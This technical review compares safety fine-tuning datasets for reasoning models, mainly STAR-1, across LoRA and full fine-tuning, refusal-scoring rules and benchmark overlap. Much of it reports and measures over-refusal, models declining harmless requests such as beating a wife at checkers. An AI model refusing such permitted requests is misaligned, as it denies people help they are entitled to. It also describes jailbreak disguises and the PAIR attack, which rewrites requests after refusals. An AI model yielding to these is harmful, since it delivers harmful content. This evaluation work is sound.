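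$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r$$

For example, suppose a model has only two weights, with a safety gradient of (2, −1) and a reasoning gradient of (0, 1). Their inner product is −1, so they conflict, and the correction changes the safety gradient to (2, 0). The safety update then no longer moves the second weight in the direction that hurts reasoning. If conflicts are common, the correction also removes much of the safety signal, so the group favours reasoning problems whose gradients conflict least with the safety gradient.

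The average reasoning score rose from 45.9% to 47.4% for the 1.5B distillation, fell from 65.5% to 64.8% for the 7B one, and rose from 73.4% to 73.8% for the 14B one. Sun and colleagues say this effectively eliminates the safety tax. The averages support that claim, but the 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Their mathematical guarantee is approximate and holds only for small steps and the kinds of reasoning problem in the training mixture, so it cannot rule out losses elsewhere. The correction also seems to contribute only part of the benefit. Without it, the 7B model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench.

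## How often harmless requests are refused

Wang and colleagues made their 915 harmless examples because models trained on STAR-1 alone refused many questions that only sounded dangerous.

A toy model shows why a dataset of purely harmful requests has this effect. Suppose the probability of refusing a prompt *x* is

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid x) = \sigma\big(b + w\,h(x)\big)$$

Here *h*(*x*) measures the signs of harm in the prompt, from 0 to 1, *w* is the weight the model gives them, and *b* is its general readiness to refuse. If every training prompt has *h* = 1, the gradients for *b* and *w* are identical, so training raises both equally. With invented values, say that *b* goes from −4 to −2 and *w* from 3 to 5:

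| Prompt | *h* | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 1 | 27% | 95% |
| Harmless, sounds dangerous | 0.5 | 8% | 62% |
| Ordinary | 0 | 2% | 12% |

A model could reach 95% by raising *w* alone, but nothing in the data favours that over raising *b*. Adding harmless examples would favour raising *w*, because they push *b* back down.

### What XSTest counts as a refusal

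*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten questions that sound dangerous but are safe, with 25 questions of each of ten types. Some use words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") or figures of speech such as killing time. Others ask about violence in video games, historical events or the private data of fictional characters. The dataset also includes 200 unsafe questions, made by slightly editing the safe ones, to catch models that comply with everything.

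Röttger and colleagues sorted the responses by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. A partial refusal might object to killing time at an airport and then suggest ways to do it. Any direct attempt at an answer counts as full compliance, even if it is wrong, while a response that only suggests alternatives counts as a full refusal. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that a model reacts to certain words regardless of the sentence's meaning.

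Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o do the sorting and gave half credit for partial refusals:

$$\text{score} = \frac{N_{\text{full compliance}} + 0.5\,N_{\text{partial refusal}}}{N_{\text{all}}}$$

Llama 2 would score 51.2% by this formula, 40.4% if partial refusals received no credit, and 62.0% if they received full credit. The scoring rule alone can therefore change a result by more than 20 points.

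### The 915 look-alikes

Wang and colleagues made their harmless examples by asking GPT-4o to rewrite each of STAR-1's 1,000 harmful requests as a completely harmless one with similar wording or structure. An example in the instructions changes a question about breaking into a house to one about breaking into a locked Excel spreadsheet. DeepSeek-R1 answered the new requests. GPT-4o then graded each response from 1 to 5 for safety, quality of reasoning and willingness to answer, and the group kept those with the top score on all three. This left 915 of the 1,000 examples, compared with the 5.8% of harmful examples that passed STAR-1's main filter.

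In one pair, the original request is for help sending a boss a link that will infect his computer with a virus, and the harmless version is for help sending him a link to computer security tips. R1's trace for the harmless version doesn't discuss whether the request is harmful. It covers the subject line, the tone and the choice of website, and the answer is a finished email. The student is therefore trained on long traces for both kinds of request, but they cite policies only when the request is harmful and otherwise just work through the task.

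The group added 100, 500 or all 915 of these examples to STAR-1 and trained two models on each mixture (judging by the averages, the 7B and 8B distillations). With the full set, the average XSTest score rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, while the safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. Wang and colleagues call the loss of safety modest, but the rate of harmful responses rose by about three fifths, from 6.0% to 9.7%. Other groups found that these two models answer nearly all XSTest questions before safety training, so the added examples seem to recover only about a third of the compliance lost to safety training. They also nearly double the size of the dataset, from 1,000 examples to 1,915.

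The look-alikes may not help more because they sound too innocent. Of the five example rewrites in GPT-4o's instructions, only the spreadsheet one keeps the alarming phrase. Hacking a Facebook account becomes recovering a locked one, and poisoning a person becomes removing weeds with natural herbicides. XSTest's questions usually keep the dangerous word or topic and make the rest of the sentence harmless. This makes them more like the harmless requests that Liu and colleagues built around the words that triggered refusals.

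In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, a separate group, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), tested the same remedy on three Qwen3 models and found a worse trade-off. Adding the harmless examples reduced refusals on XSTest by 3 to 5 points but lowered the average safety rate by 4 to 7 points, mostly because of jailbreaks. On WildJailbreak, the 4B model's safety rate dropped from 76.2% to 56.3%.

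On these models, training on STAR-1 with its harmless examples was no better than adding one sentence to the system prompt of the untrained models, telling them not to answer questions that violate regulations. At 8B, the untrained model with the added sentence had a safety rate of 84.2% and refused 12.7% of harmless requests across five tests. The trained model had a safety rate of 84.7% and refused 15.2%. The 14B results were just as close. However, the added sentence has to be present in every conversation.

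### Ten examples and the questions they block

Xie and colleagues tested s1.1-7B on XSTest after training it on each of three datasets, in full and with only ten examples. Before safety training it scored 100%. The last two columns are simple averages of the XSTest score and the safety rate on harmful prompts:

| Dataset | XSTest, full set | XSTest, ten examples | Average with safety, full set | Average with safety, ten examples |
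|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | 49.2 | 30.2 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| DirectRefusal | 49.8 | 51.8 | 74.7 | 70.6 |
| R1-ACT | 81.2 | 43.8 | 89.8 | 66.1 |

The untrained model's average is 69.2. By this measure, ten STAR-1 examples made the model worse at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, despite a safety rate of 98.2%. Equal weighting is harsh, since XSTest's questions are unusually confusing and most people rarely ask anything like them. But the model now refuses most questions of this kind, which should matter even to a user who cares mainly about safety.

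Ten examples are therefore enough to make s1.1-7B refuse, but these ten were not enough to make it tell which requests deserve a refusal.

R1-ACT's full set contains 100 harmless examples, while the ten that Xie and colleagues sampled were all harmful. They think this explains why compliance with harmless requests fell from 81.2% to 43.8%, because a model that has only seen the dataset's template end in refusal will associate the template with refusing. That is plausible, but having fewer examples overall could also explain the drop. Training on five harmful and five harmless examples would separate the two explanations and be a much fairer test of whether ten examples can be enough.

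STAR-1's own results complicate the explanation. The other 990 examples are all harmful too, yet adding them raised the share of harmless questions answered from 30.2% to 49.2%. With 250 questions, chance would normally account for a difference of only a few points, though a different sample of ten examples might score differently. Perhaps the larger, more varied set makes it harder for the model to rely on one crude rule. Even so, about half the questions went unanswered, and R1-ACT did far better with about the same number of examples. Its model was also much more likely to answer harmful BeaverTails questions, so some of its advantage comes from being more likely to answer any question, harmful or not.

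### The same dataset under other judges

Lee and colleagues report much lower refusal rates. They used LoRA and had WildGuard, an open judge model, decide whether each response to a safe XSTest question was a refusal. The first four columns give the percentage refused, so lower is better. The last gives harmful responses on StrongREJECT after training on STAR-1:

| Model | Untrained | STAR-1 | DirectRefusal | ThinkSafe | StrongREJECT, after STAR-1 |
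|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.2 | 22.4 | 83.6 | 6.4 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.2 | 10.8 | 61.6 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | 6.8 | 32.0 | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.4 | 6.8 | 37.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 0.0 | 1.2 | 8.4 | 1.2 | 77.0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 1.2 | 2.4 | 43.6 | 0.4 | 47.9 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 0.4 | 12.0 | 50.0 | 1.6 | 3.5 |

A low refusal rate is good only if the model has also become safe. The smallest distillation refused just 1.2% of harmless questions, but it still gave harmful responses to 77% of StrongREJECT prompts, so the training had hardly affected it. Among the three distillations, the one that became safest also refused the most harmless questions.

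ThinkSafe's Qwen3-4B and 8B models pass that test. Both gave harmful responses to 0.3% of StrongREJECT prompts, and they refused 2.8% and 1.2% of the harmless questions, respectively. ThinkSafe's training data includes the model's own answers to thousands of harmless prompts, which presumably keeps it from refusing too often.

Three groups have trained Qwen3-8B on STAR-1 without its harmless examples and run XSTest. It refused 6.8% of the safe questions in the tests by Lee and colleagues, 10.0% in those by Wei and colleagues, and 14.0% in those by Wang, Wang and colleagues, who used Qwen3-Guard as the judge. Comparing the 6.8% for Qwen3-8B with the 50.8 points that s1.1-7B lost doesn't show that Qwen3 is seven times better at judging requests, because the strength of the training, the judge and the treatment of partial refusals differed as well as the models.

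The three groups' refusal rates differed even before safety training, at 0.4%, 0.8% and 3.2%. That gap must come from how they ran or judged the test. The rest of the disagreement could come from the training, or from a judge that is stricter about the hedged answers safety-trained models tend to give. Comparisons within one study are much more reliable, and they generally show that STAR-1 increases refusals of harmless questions and that DirectRefusal usually increases them far more.

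### Harmless prompts that models really do refuse

XSTest is also getting easy. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models on several over-refusal datasets. On average, the models refused 12.1% of XSTest's questions and 40.5% of *FalseReject*'s own prompts.

FalseReject's requests come from language models that compete with each other. One model extracts people, places, objects and concepts from toxic prompts and records how they are related. A second uses this to write a harmless request that looks harmful, and a third judges whether it is actually unsafe. A pool of other models then responds to the draft. If none of them refuses, the second model tries again using the feedback. If at least one refuses, a final model checks that the request is both harmless and likely to provoke refusals. STAR-1's harmless look-alikes were not tested this way, so some of them may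 teach a model to answer questions it would have answered anyway.

The resulting dataset has about 15,000 training prompts in 44 categories, plus 1,100 test prompts that human annotators checked. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training responses for reasoning models. Each response separates the safe reading of the request from any unsafe one, answers the safe reading in full, and explains the concern about the other. This suits ambiguous questions better than either answering or refusing outright. The dataset's "useful safety rate" reflects this by giving full credit to a careful partial answer on harmless prompts, where STAR-1's formula would give half.

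DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with 87.5% of the test prompts and had a useful safety rate of 99.7%, while GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully complied with fewer than half. The prompts were deliberately selected to favour those that models refuse, so these figures do not estimate how often the models refuse ordinary users.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that fine-tuning on FalseReject substantially reduces unnecessary refusals without compromising safety. If so, hard harmless examples may be more useful than additional harmful ones. But FalseReject's training set is fifteen times the size of STAR-1, so the result doesn't support the idea that a small dataset can teach a model to judge which requests to refuse.

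### Looking up the rules only when needed

Wang, Wang and colleagues think STAR-1's policy reasoning is partly why models trained on it refuse harmless requests. When a user asks how to beat his wife at checkers, a Qwen3 model trained on STAR-1 and its harmless examples applies the harassment policy, concludes that winning might demean her, and refuses. Llama 2 made the same mistake in 2023, when it refused to help with much the same question.

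An alternative, Adaptive Safe Context Learning, keeps the safety rules outside the model, in a document with 107 entries in 21 categories. The model can look up relevant entries with a tool or answer without it. Without additional training, the 8B model became much safer with the tool but refused 22.7% of harmless requests across five tests.

Training starts with about 3,500 supervised examples. About 1,000 are harmful requests, and the rest are harmless requests that sound dangerous, some answered with a lookup of the rules and some without. The loss excludes the text of the retrieved rules, so the model learns to use them without memorising them. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a safe response to a harmful prompt earns 1.5 points. On a harmless prompt, a safe response earns 0.5 points and answering the request earns another 1.0, so a refusal earns only a third of the available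 reward.

The model tended to look up rules too often. A penalty of just 0.1 for doing so on harmless prompts made it stop altogether on those prompts within 50 steps. The group instead gave more weight to whichever choice was rarer among the responses to a prompt. Leaving out the upper and lower limits on the weights, the formula for response *i* is

$$A_i = w_i\,\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad w_i = \frac{(n/n_i)^{0.5}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (n/n_j)^{0.5}}$$

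Here *R* is the reward, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over the *n* responses, and $n_i$ is the number that made the same choice as response *i*. If six of eight responses use the tool, each of the six gets a weight of 0.85 and each of the other two gets 1.46.

Results for Qwen3-8B, in percent:

| Training | Safety rate | XSTest refused | OR-Bench-Hard refused | Refused, five tests |
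|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9 | 3.2 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| STAR-1 | 91.2 | 14.0 | 54.5 | 18.9 |
| STAR-1 + 915 harmless | 84.7 | 10.8 | 50.3 | 15.2 |
| Adaptive, supervised stage | 97.2 | 12.4 | 43.8 | 15.0 |
| Adaptive, full method | 99.0 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 4.3 |

The full method is safer than STAR-1 and, on average, refuses fewer harmless requests than the untrained model. Some of this advantage probably comes from overlap between training and testing. Qwen3-Guard supplied the training rewards and also judged the tests, and the harmless training prompts came from OR-Bench, the project that produced the test with by far the largest improvement. On XSTest, the final model still refuses slightly more harmless requests than the untrained one.

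The special weighting does not explain the low refusal rate either. The 4B model refused 4.4% of harmless requests when trained with ordinary GRPO and the same tool and rewards, compared with 6.0% for the weighted version, which was better at general reasoning. Most of the reduction in refusals came during reinforcement learning, when the model was rewarded for answering harmless requests, much as in TARS. Training on STAR-1's 915 look-alikes gives the model examples of answers but never penalises its own refusals.

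## Whether the gains carry over to other models and training methods

Lee and colleagues trained three of DeepSeek's distilled models on STAR-1 while testing ThinkSafe, their method of having a model write its own safety examples. Two of the three hardly became safer, although Wang and colleagues had used STAR-1 to make the same models refuse nearly every plain harmful request. Both groups used StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak with Llama-Guard as the judge, so subtracting Wang's safety rates from 100 makes them comparable to Lee's results. The table gives harmful-response rates in percent before and after training on STAR-1, with Wang's results in the full fine-tuning columns and Lee's in the LoRA columns.

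| R1 distillation | StrongREJECT, full fine-tuning | StrongREJECT, LoRA | WildJailbreak, full fine-tuning | WildJailbreak, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 81.8 → 6.7 | 82.1 → 77.0 | 46.8 → 15.2 | 51.6 → 49.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 63.9 → 1.0 | 63.6 → 47.9 | 50.0 → 12.4 | 53.2 → 48.8 |
| Llama 8B | 40.9 → 0.0 | 54.0 → 3.5 | 46.8 → 7.2 | 49.7 → 17.6 |

On StrongREJECT, the two groups' figures for the untrained 1.5B and 7B models agree to within 0.3 points. The judge and the prompts therefore can't explain why the smallest model ended at 6.7% in one study and 77.0% in the other. (The untrained 8B model differs by 13 points, perhaps because Lee's group sampled its responses at random while Wang's always took the most probable next token.)

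Most other results are closer to Wang's. Xie and colleagues almost eliminated harmful responses to StrongREJECT by fully fine-tuning s1.1-7B, a different reasoning model. The 1.5B distillation also became much safer when In and colleagues trained it on STAR-1. Wei and colleagues had less success with that model, and about half of the WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded against it.

### What differed in the training

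Lee and colleagues say their baselines follow the original settings, and their STAR-1 baseline does use the same examples, five passes and learning rate of 0.00001. But Wang's group trained every weight, while Lee's trained a LoRA correction of rank 32 to the query and value matrices in the model's attention layers. The usual form of LoRA also multiplies the correction by a constant, α, divided by the rank. Lee's group set α to 16, which halves the correction.

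The query and value matrices hold about 5% of the weights in the two Qwen models and 8% in the Llama model. All the other weights stay fixed, including those in the MLP layers, which process each token separately and contain most of the model's weights.

The batches were also smaller, at 8 examples instead of 128, so Lee's models received 625 updates while Wang's received 40. Each of Lee's updates may have changed the model too little, though, because people who use LoRA usually set the learning rate several times higher than they would for full fine-tuning, and Lee's group did not raise it.

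Other safety datasets also did much worse under Lee's settings than in earlier studies, so the problem isn't specific to STAR-1. When Wang's group trained the 1.5B and 7B distillations on all 40,000 SafeChain examples, the harmful-response rate on StrongREJECT fell to 35.1% for both. With SafeChain under Lee's settings, the rates were 76.7% and 54.6%. SAFEPATH's eight-token sentence had reduced the 8B model's rate to zero on the original study's sample of StrongREJECT, but in Lee's tests the rate fell only from 54.0% to 51.4%.

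ThinkSafe also did poorly on the 1.5B distillation, leaving it at 74.1%, and none of the six methods in the comparison got that model below 73%. Lee's tables rank ThinkSafe above STAR-1 at this size, but the ranking means little because the training barely affected the model. The STAR-1 model that Wang's group trained was far safer than either of the two in Lee's tables.

For the 1.5B model, training for longer under the same settings doesn't seem to help much. Three passes through SafeChain in batches of 8, or about 15,000 updates, lowered the rate of harmful responses by only five points. The small gain is therefore more likely due to training only the query and value matrices than to too few updates, though a higher learning rate might still have worked.

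### Why the 8B model responded

The same LoRA settings made the 8B distillation much safer, so they can't be the whole explanation. That model seems generally easier to push towards refusal. It lost little safety when Wang's group trained it on STAR-1 without the reasoning traces, and SAFEPATH used far fewer prompts for it than for the 7B model.

This may be partly because DeepSeek built the 8B distillation on a general-purpose Llama model, but built the 1.5B and 7B ones on versions of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics. A model that has seen more ordinary text about crime and danger might need only a little safety training. The difference shows up with Lee's gentler training, but full fine-tuning changes the models enough to hide it.

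The 14B distillation, which also comes from a general-purpose model, fits this account. In *STAR-S*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained it on STAR-1 as a baseline for their own method. They used LoRA for their fine-tuning, presumably including this baseline. The model's average safety rate on two sets of plain harmful requests rose from 60.4% to 98.6%. Its harmful-response rate on WildJailbreak fell from 68.8% to 26.7%, a larger reduction than for any of Lee's three distillations.

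### Rank-one corrections that work

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) provides stronger evidence that LoRA itself is not to blame. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained the 7B, 8B and 14B distillations on DirectRefusal, using ten passes through the data for LoRA and five for full fine-tuning, and tested the models after each pass.

LoRA made all three models about as safe on StrongREJECT as full fine-tuning did. Full fine-tuning clearly weakened their reasoning, but LoRA kept their scores in mathematics, science and programming close to the originals. With LoRA, the 14B model lost a little on programming and the 8B model on AIME, while the 7B model improved slightly.

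The corrections had rank 1. For a typical MLP matrix in the 14B model, with about 71 million weights, that means about 19,000 trainable numbers. Higher ranks did no better. Lee's corrections had rank 32 and still failed on the 7B model, so the failure was not due to low rank.

Where the correction goes matters more. Xue and Mirzasoleiman applied theirs to the MLP layers, and adding the attention layers made little difference. Within the MLP layers, training only the "up" projection, which expands each token's representation, worked at least as well as training all three matrices. Training only the "down" projection, which compresses the representation again, was noticeably worse. In the 14B model, correcting only sixteen middle layers was nearly enough, unlike correcting sixteen early or late ones.

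They did not try LoRA on attention layers alone, as Lee's group did. The two groups' results for the 7B model on DirectRefusal-style data suggest that the choice of layers may matter. With LoRA on MLP layers, the model became about as safe as with full fine-tuning, but with LoRA on query and value matrices, it still gave harmful responses to 33.6% of StrongREJECT prompts. The two versions of the dataset also differed in their prompts, and the models were trained for different numbers of passes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of layer choice.

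*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) also argues for LoRA over full fine-tuning in safety training, using 4,000 jailbreak examples.

One result seems to contradict all this. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B with QLoRA, the original DirectRefusal data left its safety rates unchanged, while the rewritten data made it very safe. Both runs trained rank-16 adapters on the attention and MLP layers for 15 epochs, at the learning rate Lee's group used.

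Until another group repeats this run, it is poor evidence about LoRA. It would mean that LoRA works only if the data is in the model's own words, but Xue and Mirzasoleiman succeeded with unrewritten refusals and a much smaller correction. It is also suspicious that the safety rates exactly match the untrained model's after more than 900 updates, although the harmful-response rate on BeaverTails did rise slightly, from 55.1% to 56.8%.

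The best explanation for Lee's weak results is therefore that the training changed the wrong layers, used a low learning rate, and was applied to two models whose behavior is hard to change. Training the 1.5B distillation on STAR-1 several times, varying only the learning rate and which weights are updated, would test this with little compute. Lee's group acknowledges that full fine-tuning may give different results and leaves the comparison to future work.

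### A theory of when LoRA preserves ability

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also offer a theory of why a small correction can add safety without damaging reasoning. They measured how full fine-tuning had changed each weight matrix of the 14B model, using a quantity called stable rank or intrinsic dimension:

$$\text{intdim}(M) = \frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_2^2}$$

The ratio is the sum of the squares of the matrix's entries divided by the square of the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. It is 1 if the matrix acts in a single direction, and higher if it acts about equally in many. For most layers it was between 40 and 100, so full fine-tuning had changed the model in far more directions than seem necessary for refusal.

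Their mathematical model is a linear one that starts out perfect at a base task, which stands for reasoning, and then trains on a second task, which stands for safety. Let $\Theta_b$ and $\Theta_s$ be the matrices that solve the two tasks, $r_s$ the rank of $\Theta_s$, and *C* the loss of a model that always predicts zero. After LoRA training with rank *r*, the two losses satisfy

$$L_s \ge C\left(1-\frac{r}{\text{intdim}(\Theta_s)}\right)_+, \qquad L_b \le C\,\frac{r-r_s}{\text{intdim}(\Theta_b)} + \text{a small term}$$

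The plus sign means that negative values count as zero, and the second bound applies when *r* is at least $r_s$. The first bound means that LoRA cannot learn a safety task with many more dimensions than LoRA's rank. The second bound limits the damage to the base task, and the limit depends on how far the rank exceeds what is needed.

Suppose safety needs a rank of 1 and the correction has a rank of 16, which is 15 more than necessary. If the base task has an intrinsic dimension of 118.5, one of the values in the paper's simulations, the damage is at most about 13% of *C*. If the dimension is 15.5, the bound is 97%, so it guarantees hardly any protection. LoRA should therefore work best when adding a simple ability while preserving a complicated one.

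The theory is less convincing about full fine-tuning. In the linear model, full fine-tuning destroys performance on the base task, with a loss of at least *C*. But the theory describes training to convergence, which is unrealistic with a thousand refusals. Wang's recipe stops long before that, after 40 small updates, so real reasoning models lose only a few points even when it trains all their weights.

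As a check, Xue and Mirzasoleiman applied LoRA to a small chat model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, and tested it on simple language tasks. This time, LoRA did not balance safety and ability well. They attribute this to instruction following being a simpler ability than reasoning, with fewer dimensions, but they did not measure the dimension of either. The reason could instead be size, since this model was smaller than the three on which LoRA had worked well, and LoRA also worked poorly on a 1.5B reasoning model in Lee's tests.

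### Newer models that already refuse

Alibaba's Qwen3 models are newer than the R1 distillations, and most start out much safer. Lee and colleagues trained four of them on STAR-1 with the same LoRA settings. Harmful-response rates in percent, before and after:

| Model | StrongREJECT | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 66.5 → 38.0 | 68.4 → 56.6 | 52.8 → 50.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.1 → 7.7 | 52.7 → 37.4 | 51.1 → 46.6 |
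| Qwen3-4B | 8.3 → 5.8 | 38.2 → 33.7 | 43.0 → 35.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5 → 1.3 | 35.1 → 24.4 | 38.4 → 29.3 |

Averaged over the three tests, the two smaller models improved by 14 and 16 points and the two larger ones by 5 and 8. Some of that difference arose because there was little to fix on StrongREJECT, where Qwen3-8B gave harmful responses to only 14 of the 313 prompts before training and to 4 afterwards. But all four models had much room to improve on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, and training on STAR-1 eliminated no more than about 30% of the harmful responses on either test.

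Much of this weakness again seems to come from Lee's training settings. On WildJailbreak, training Qwen3-8B on STAR-1 eliminated about a quarter of its harmful responses in Lee's tests, but about two thirds of successful attacks in Wei and colleagues' tests. Wu and colleagues found a reduction close to the latter for Qwen3-14B, from 56.6% to 22.8%. The judges differed, so the rates are not comparable, but the choice of judge alone is unlikely to explain such different proportions.

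The choice of layers matters less for these models than it did for the 1.5B distillation. ThinkSafe used the same LoRA settings and lowered WildJailbreak rates to about 7% for both Qwen3-4B and 8B, but it had far more examples than STAR-1, and its prompts came from WildJailbreak's own training data. Lee's group also trained Qwen3-8B with SAFEPATH's eight-token sentence on ThinkSafe's full set of prompts instead of the usual 400. The WildJailbreak rate was 20.0% with the full set, compared with 39.5% with 400 prompts. With light training of this kind, a few hundred examples are too few for Qwen3-8B, even when it is being trained to produce only a single sentence.

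In the original results, STAR-1 produced its largest improvements on plain harmful requests. Qwen3 models with 4 billion or more parameters already refuse most of these, so a developer with a recent model has less to gain from STAR-1 than those results suggest.

### Chat models do better without the traces

Wang and colleagues also tried STAR-1 on three ordinary chat models, which answer without reasoning first. They trained each one twice, on the full examples and on the answers alone. Average safety rates in percent:

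| Chat model | Untrained | STAR-1 | STAR-1 without traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 81.6 | 94.1 | 94.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 80.7 | 93.8 | 97.5 |
| Llama 8B | 85.0 | 91.4 | 97.7 |

The gains carry over to chat models, but the traces from Wang's group slightly reduce them. The average safety gain was 10.7 points with traces and 14.3 without. For the distilled models of the same sizes, by contrast, deleting the traces reduced safety by 18.5 points on average.

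Wang and colleagues suggest that the reasoning style disrupts a chat model's existing safety behavior, possibly through catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases what a model learned earlier. Their results don't show any forgetting of safety, since training with traces raised the safety rate of all three models on all four tests, although the models improved less than they did with answers alone.

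A more ordinary explanation is that a chat model has to learn to write reasoning traces as well as to refuse. A STAR-1 refusal is often only a few sentences long, so most of the text in the full examples is reasoning. When the reasoning is removed, the model trains only on the refusal. This explanation also fits the results for distilled models, which already write traces and need to learn what to put in them.

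The extra safety from training without traces may come with more refusals of harmless requests. On plain requests, both versions scored 98% or higher for every model. They differed on WildChat and WildJailbreak, where Llama 8B scored 78.6% and 87.2% with traces and 91.1% and 99.6% without. A model trained only on refusals that rejects 99.6% of disguised requests may well also reject many harmless requests that resemble them. Wang's group reports only safety rates for these chat models, so the results can't show whether this happens.

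### No tests above 32 billion parameters

The largest model that Wang and colleagues trained on STAR-1 has 32 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion in DeepSeek-R1. They left out DeepSeek's 70B distillation, which was built from an instruction-tuned model and so had earlier refusal behavior that training could recover.

None of the later studies uses larger models, and most stop at smaller ones. Wu's group trained 14B models on STAR-1. Xie and colleagues went up to 32B, but with DirectRefusal rather than STAR-1. Lee and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B and 32B but did not include STAR-1 in that comparison. Both Xie's and Lee's groups list models of 70 billion parameters or more as future work. None of these papers provides evidence about STAR-1 on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable systems of its time.

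In Wang's results, the share of harmful responses that STAR-1 eliminates does not decline with model size up to 32B, which is encouraging in one respect. However, these results come from five distilled models with little safety training, and a frontier model would have had a great deal.

Lee's figures for Qwen3 models without added safety fine-tuning suggest that such a test could show improvement mainly on disguised harmful requests. The 14B and 32B models gave harmful responses to only 3.2% and 5.1% of the plain requests in StrongREJECT, but to about 35% of the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, only slightly below the 8B model's 38.4%.

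## Whether the gains carry over to other tests and to attacks

Even the newer Qwen3 models give harmful responses to more than a third of WildJailbreak's prompts, so it matters whether STAR-1's gains on that test extend to disguised requests in general. WildJailbreak is a poor test of this because it is so close to the training data. Wang and colleagues took 261,000 of their raw prompts from it, 49% of the total, then used 250 of its jailbreak prompts as one of their four safety tests. Yet they describe WildJailbreak and WildChat as harder tests with out-of-distribution prompts, meaning prompts unlike those in the training data. The five distilled models gained an average of 35.4 points on WildJailbreak and 21.4 on WildChat.

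### Where the test prompts come from

Language models wrote WildJailbreak's jailbreak prompts, using tactics learned from real conversations with chatbots. The training candidates and the 250 test prompts therefore draw on the same tactics for disguising requests, though the individual prompts differ. WildChat supplied some of those conversations, so the WildChat test is also indirectly linked to the training data. That link is weaker because Wang's group chose the test's real user messages for their toxicity rather than for any disguise.

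The 100 requests in JBB-Behaviors follow OpenAI's usage policies, which also helped shape STAR-1's eight categories of harm, so the test and the training data share an idea of what counts as harmful. They probably share some sources too, because safety datasets often reuse material from one another. The STAR-1 preprint does not trace the individual requests in JBB-Behaviors or StrongREJECT to earlier collections.

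Later studies tested STAR-1 on datasets that were also in its raw pool:

| Test | Link to STAR-1's raw pool |
|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | Supplied 261,000 prompts |
| BeaverTails | Supplied 185,100 prompts |
| HarmBench | Supplied 300 prompts |
| AdvBench | Two of the 18 sources sample from it |
| WildChat | A source of WildJailbreak's tactics |
| JBB-Behaviors | Shares OpenAI's usage policies as a guide |
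| StrongREJECT | None stated |

The last stage of selection removed examples from overrepresented sources, so a source that supplied much of the pool did not necessarily supply much of the final thousand.

### What the overlap filter misses

Wang and colleagues also used their three checks for repeated prompts to compare the training data with the test prompts, again with similarity thresholds of 0.6 for vocabulary and 0.7 for meaning. The third check looks for shared runs of words, and they always used its loosest setting, eight words. That setting cannot catch a copy of "How to make a bomb?", which has only five words, but the other two checks should.

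Longer prompts are a bigger problem. If every word had the same weight, the vocabulary similarity of two prompts with *m* and *n* different words, *s* of them shared, would be

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{mn}}$$

If every word counted equally, two jailbreaks of 100 different words each could share 59 of them and stay below the threshold. The actual weights make a shared disguise even harder to detect, because words that appear in many prompts count for less. The stock phrases of a popular disguise are among those words, so the score depends mostly on subject matter.

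Suppose a training prompt asks the model to play a retired forger reminiscing about his passports, and a test prompt asks it to play a retired safecracker reminiscing about his bank jobs. The pair might well pass all three checks. The model could learn from the first prompt to refuse requests for criminals' memoirs, and so handle the second correctly without getting better at recognising harmful requests disguised in new ways.

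A better test would use only disguises that never appear in the training data. The STAR-1 preprint does not report such a test. It also does not mention checking the training prompts against HarmBench or BeaverTails, which the study used as sources of prompts and not as tests. Later results on those two datasets may therefore involve exact copies of training prompts.

However, overlap is probably not the main reason for the high WildJailbreak scores. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal, whose questions come from BeaverTails, its safety rate on WildJailbreak reached 98.8%, compared with 95.6% after STAR-1. A model trained strongly enough to refuse will refuse disguised requests even if it has not seen the disguises before.

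High scores on a fixed list of prompts are also weak evidence of how well a model resists an attacker who adapts. STAR-1's published 7B model gave harmful responses to 12.4% of the WildJailbreak prompts, but the PAIR attack succeeded against it on 42% of questions in tests by Zhang and colleagues. The judges and requests differed, so the figures are not directly comparable. The most obvious reason for the gap is that PAIR rewrites a request after each refusal, while a fixed test tries each prompt once.

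### One response and one verdict

The safety rate leaves out a lot of information because it depends on one response per prompt and one verdict from Llama-Guard. Wang's group chose Llama-Guard because earlier research had found it better than OpenAI's moderation service, HarmBench's own judge or searching for refusal phrases.

When the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", a flat refusal and a compassionate reply that suggests a helpline both count as safe, and unreadable text may too. A vague hint and a complete set of instructions both count as unsafe.

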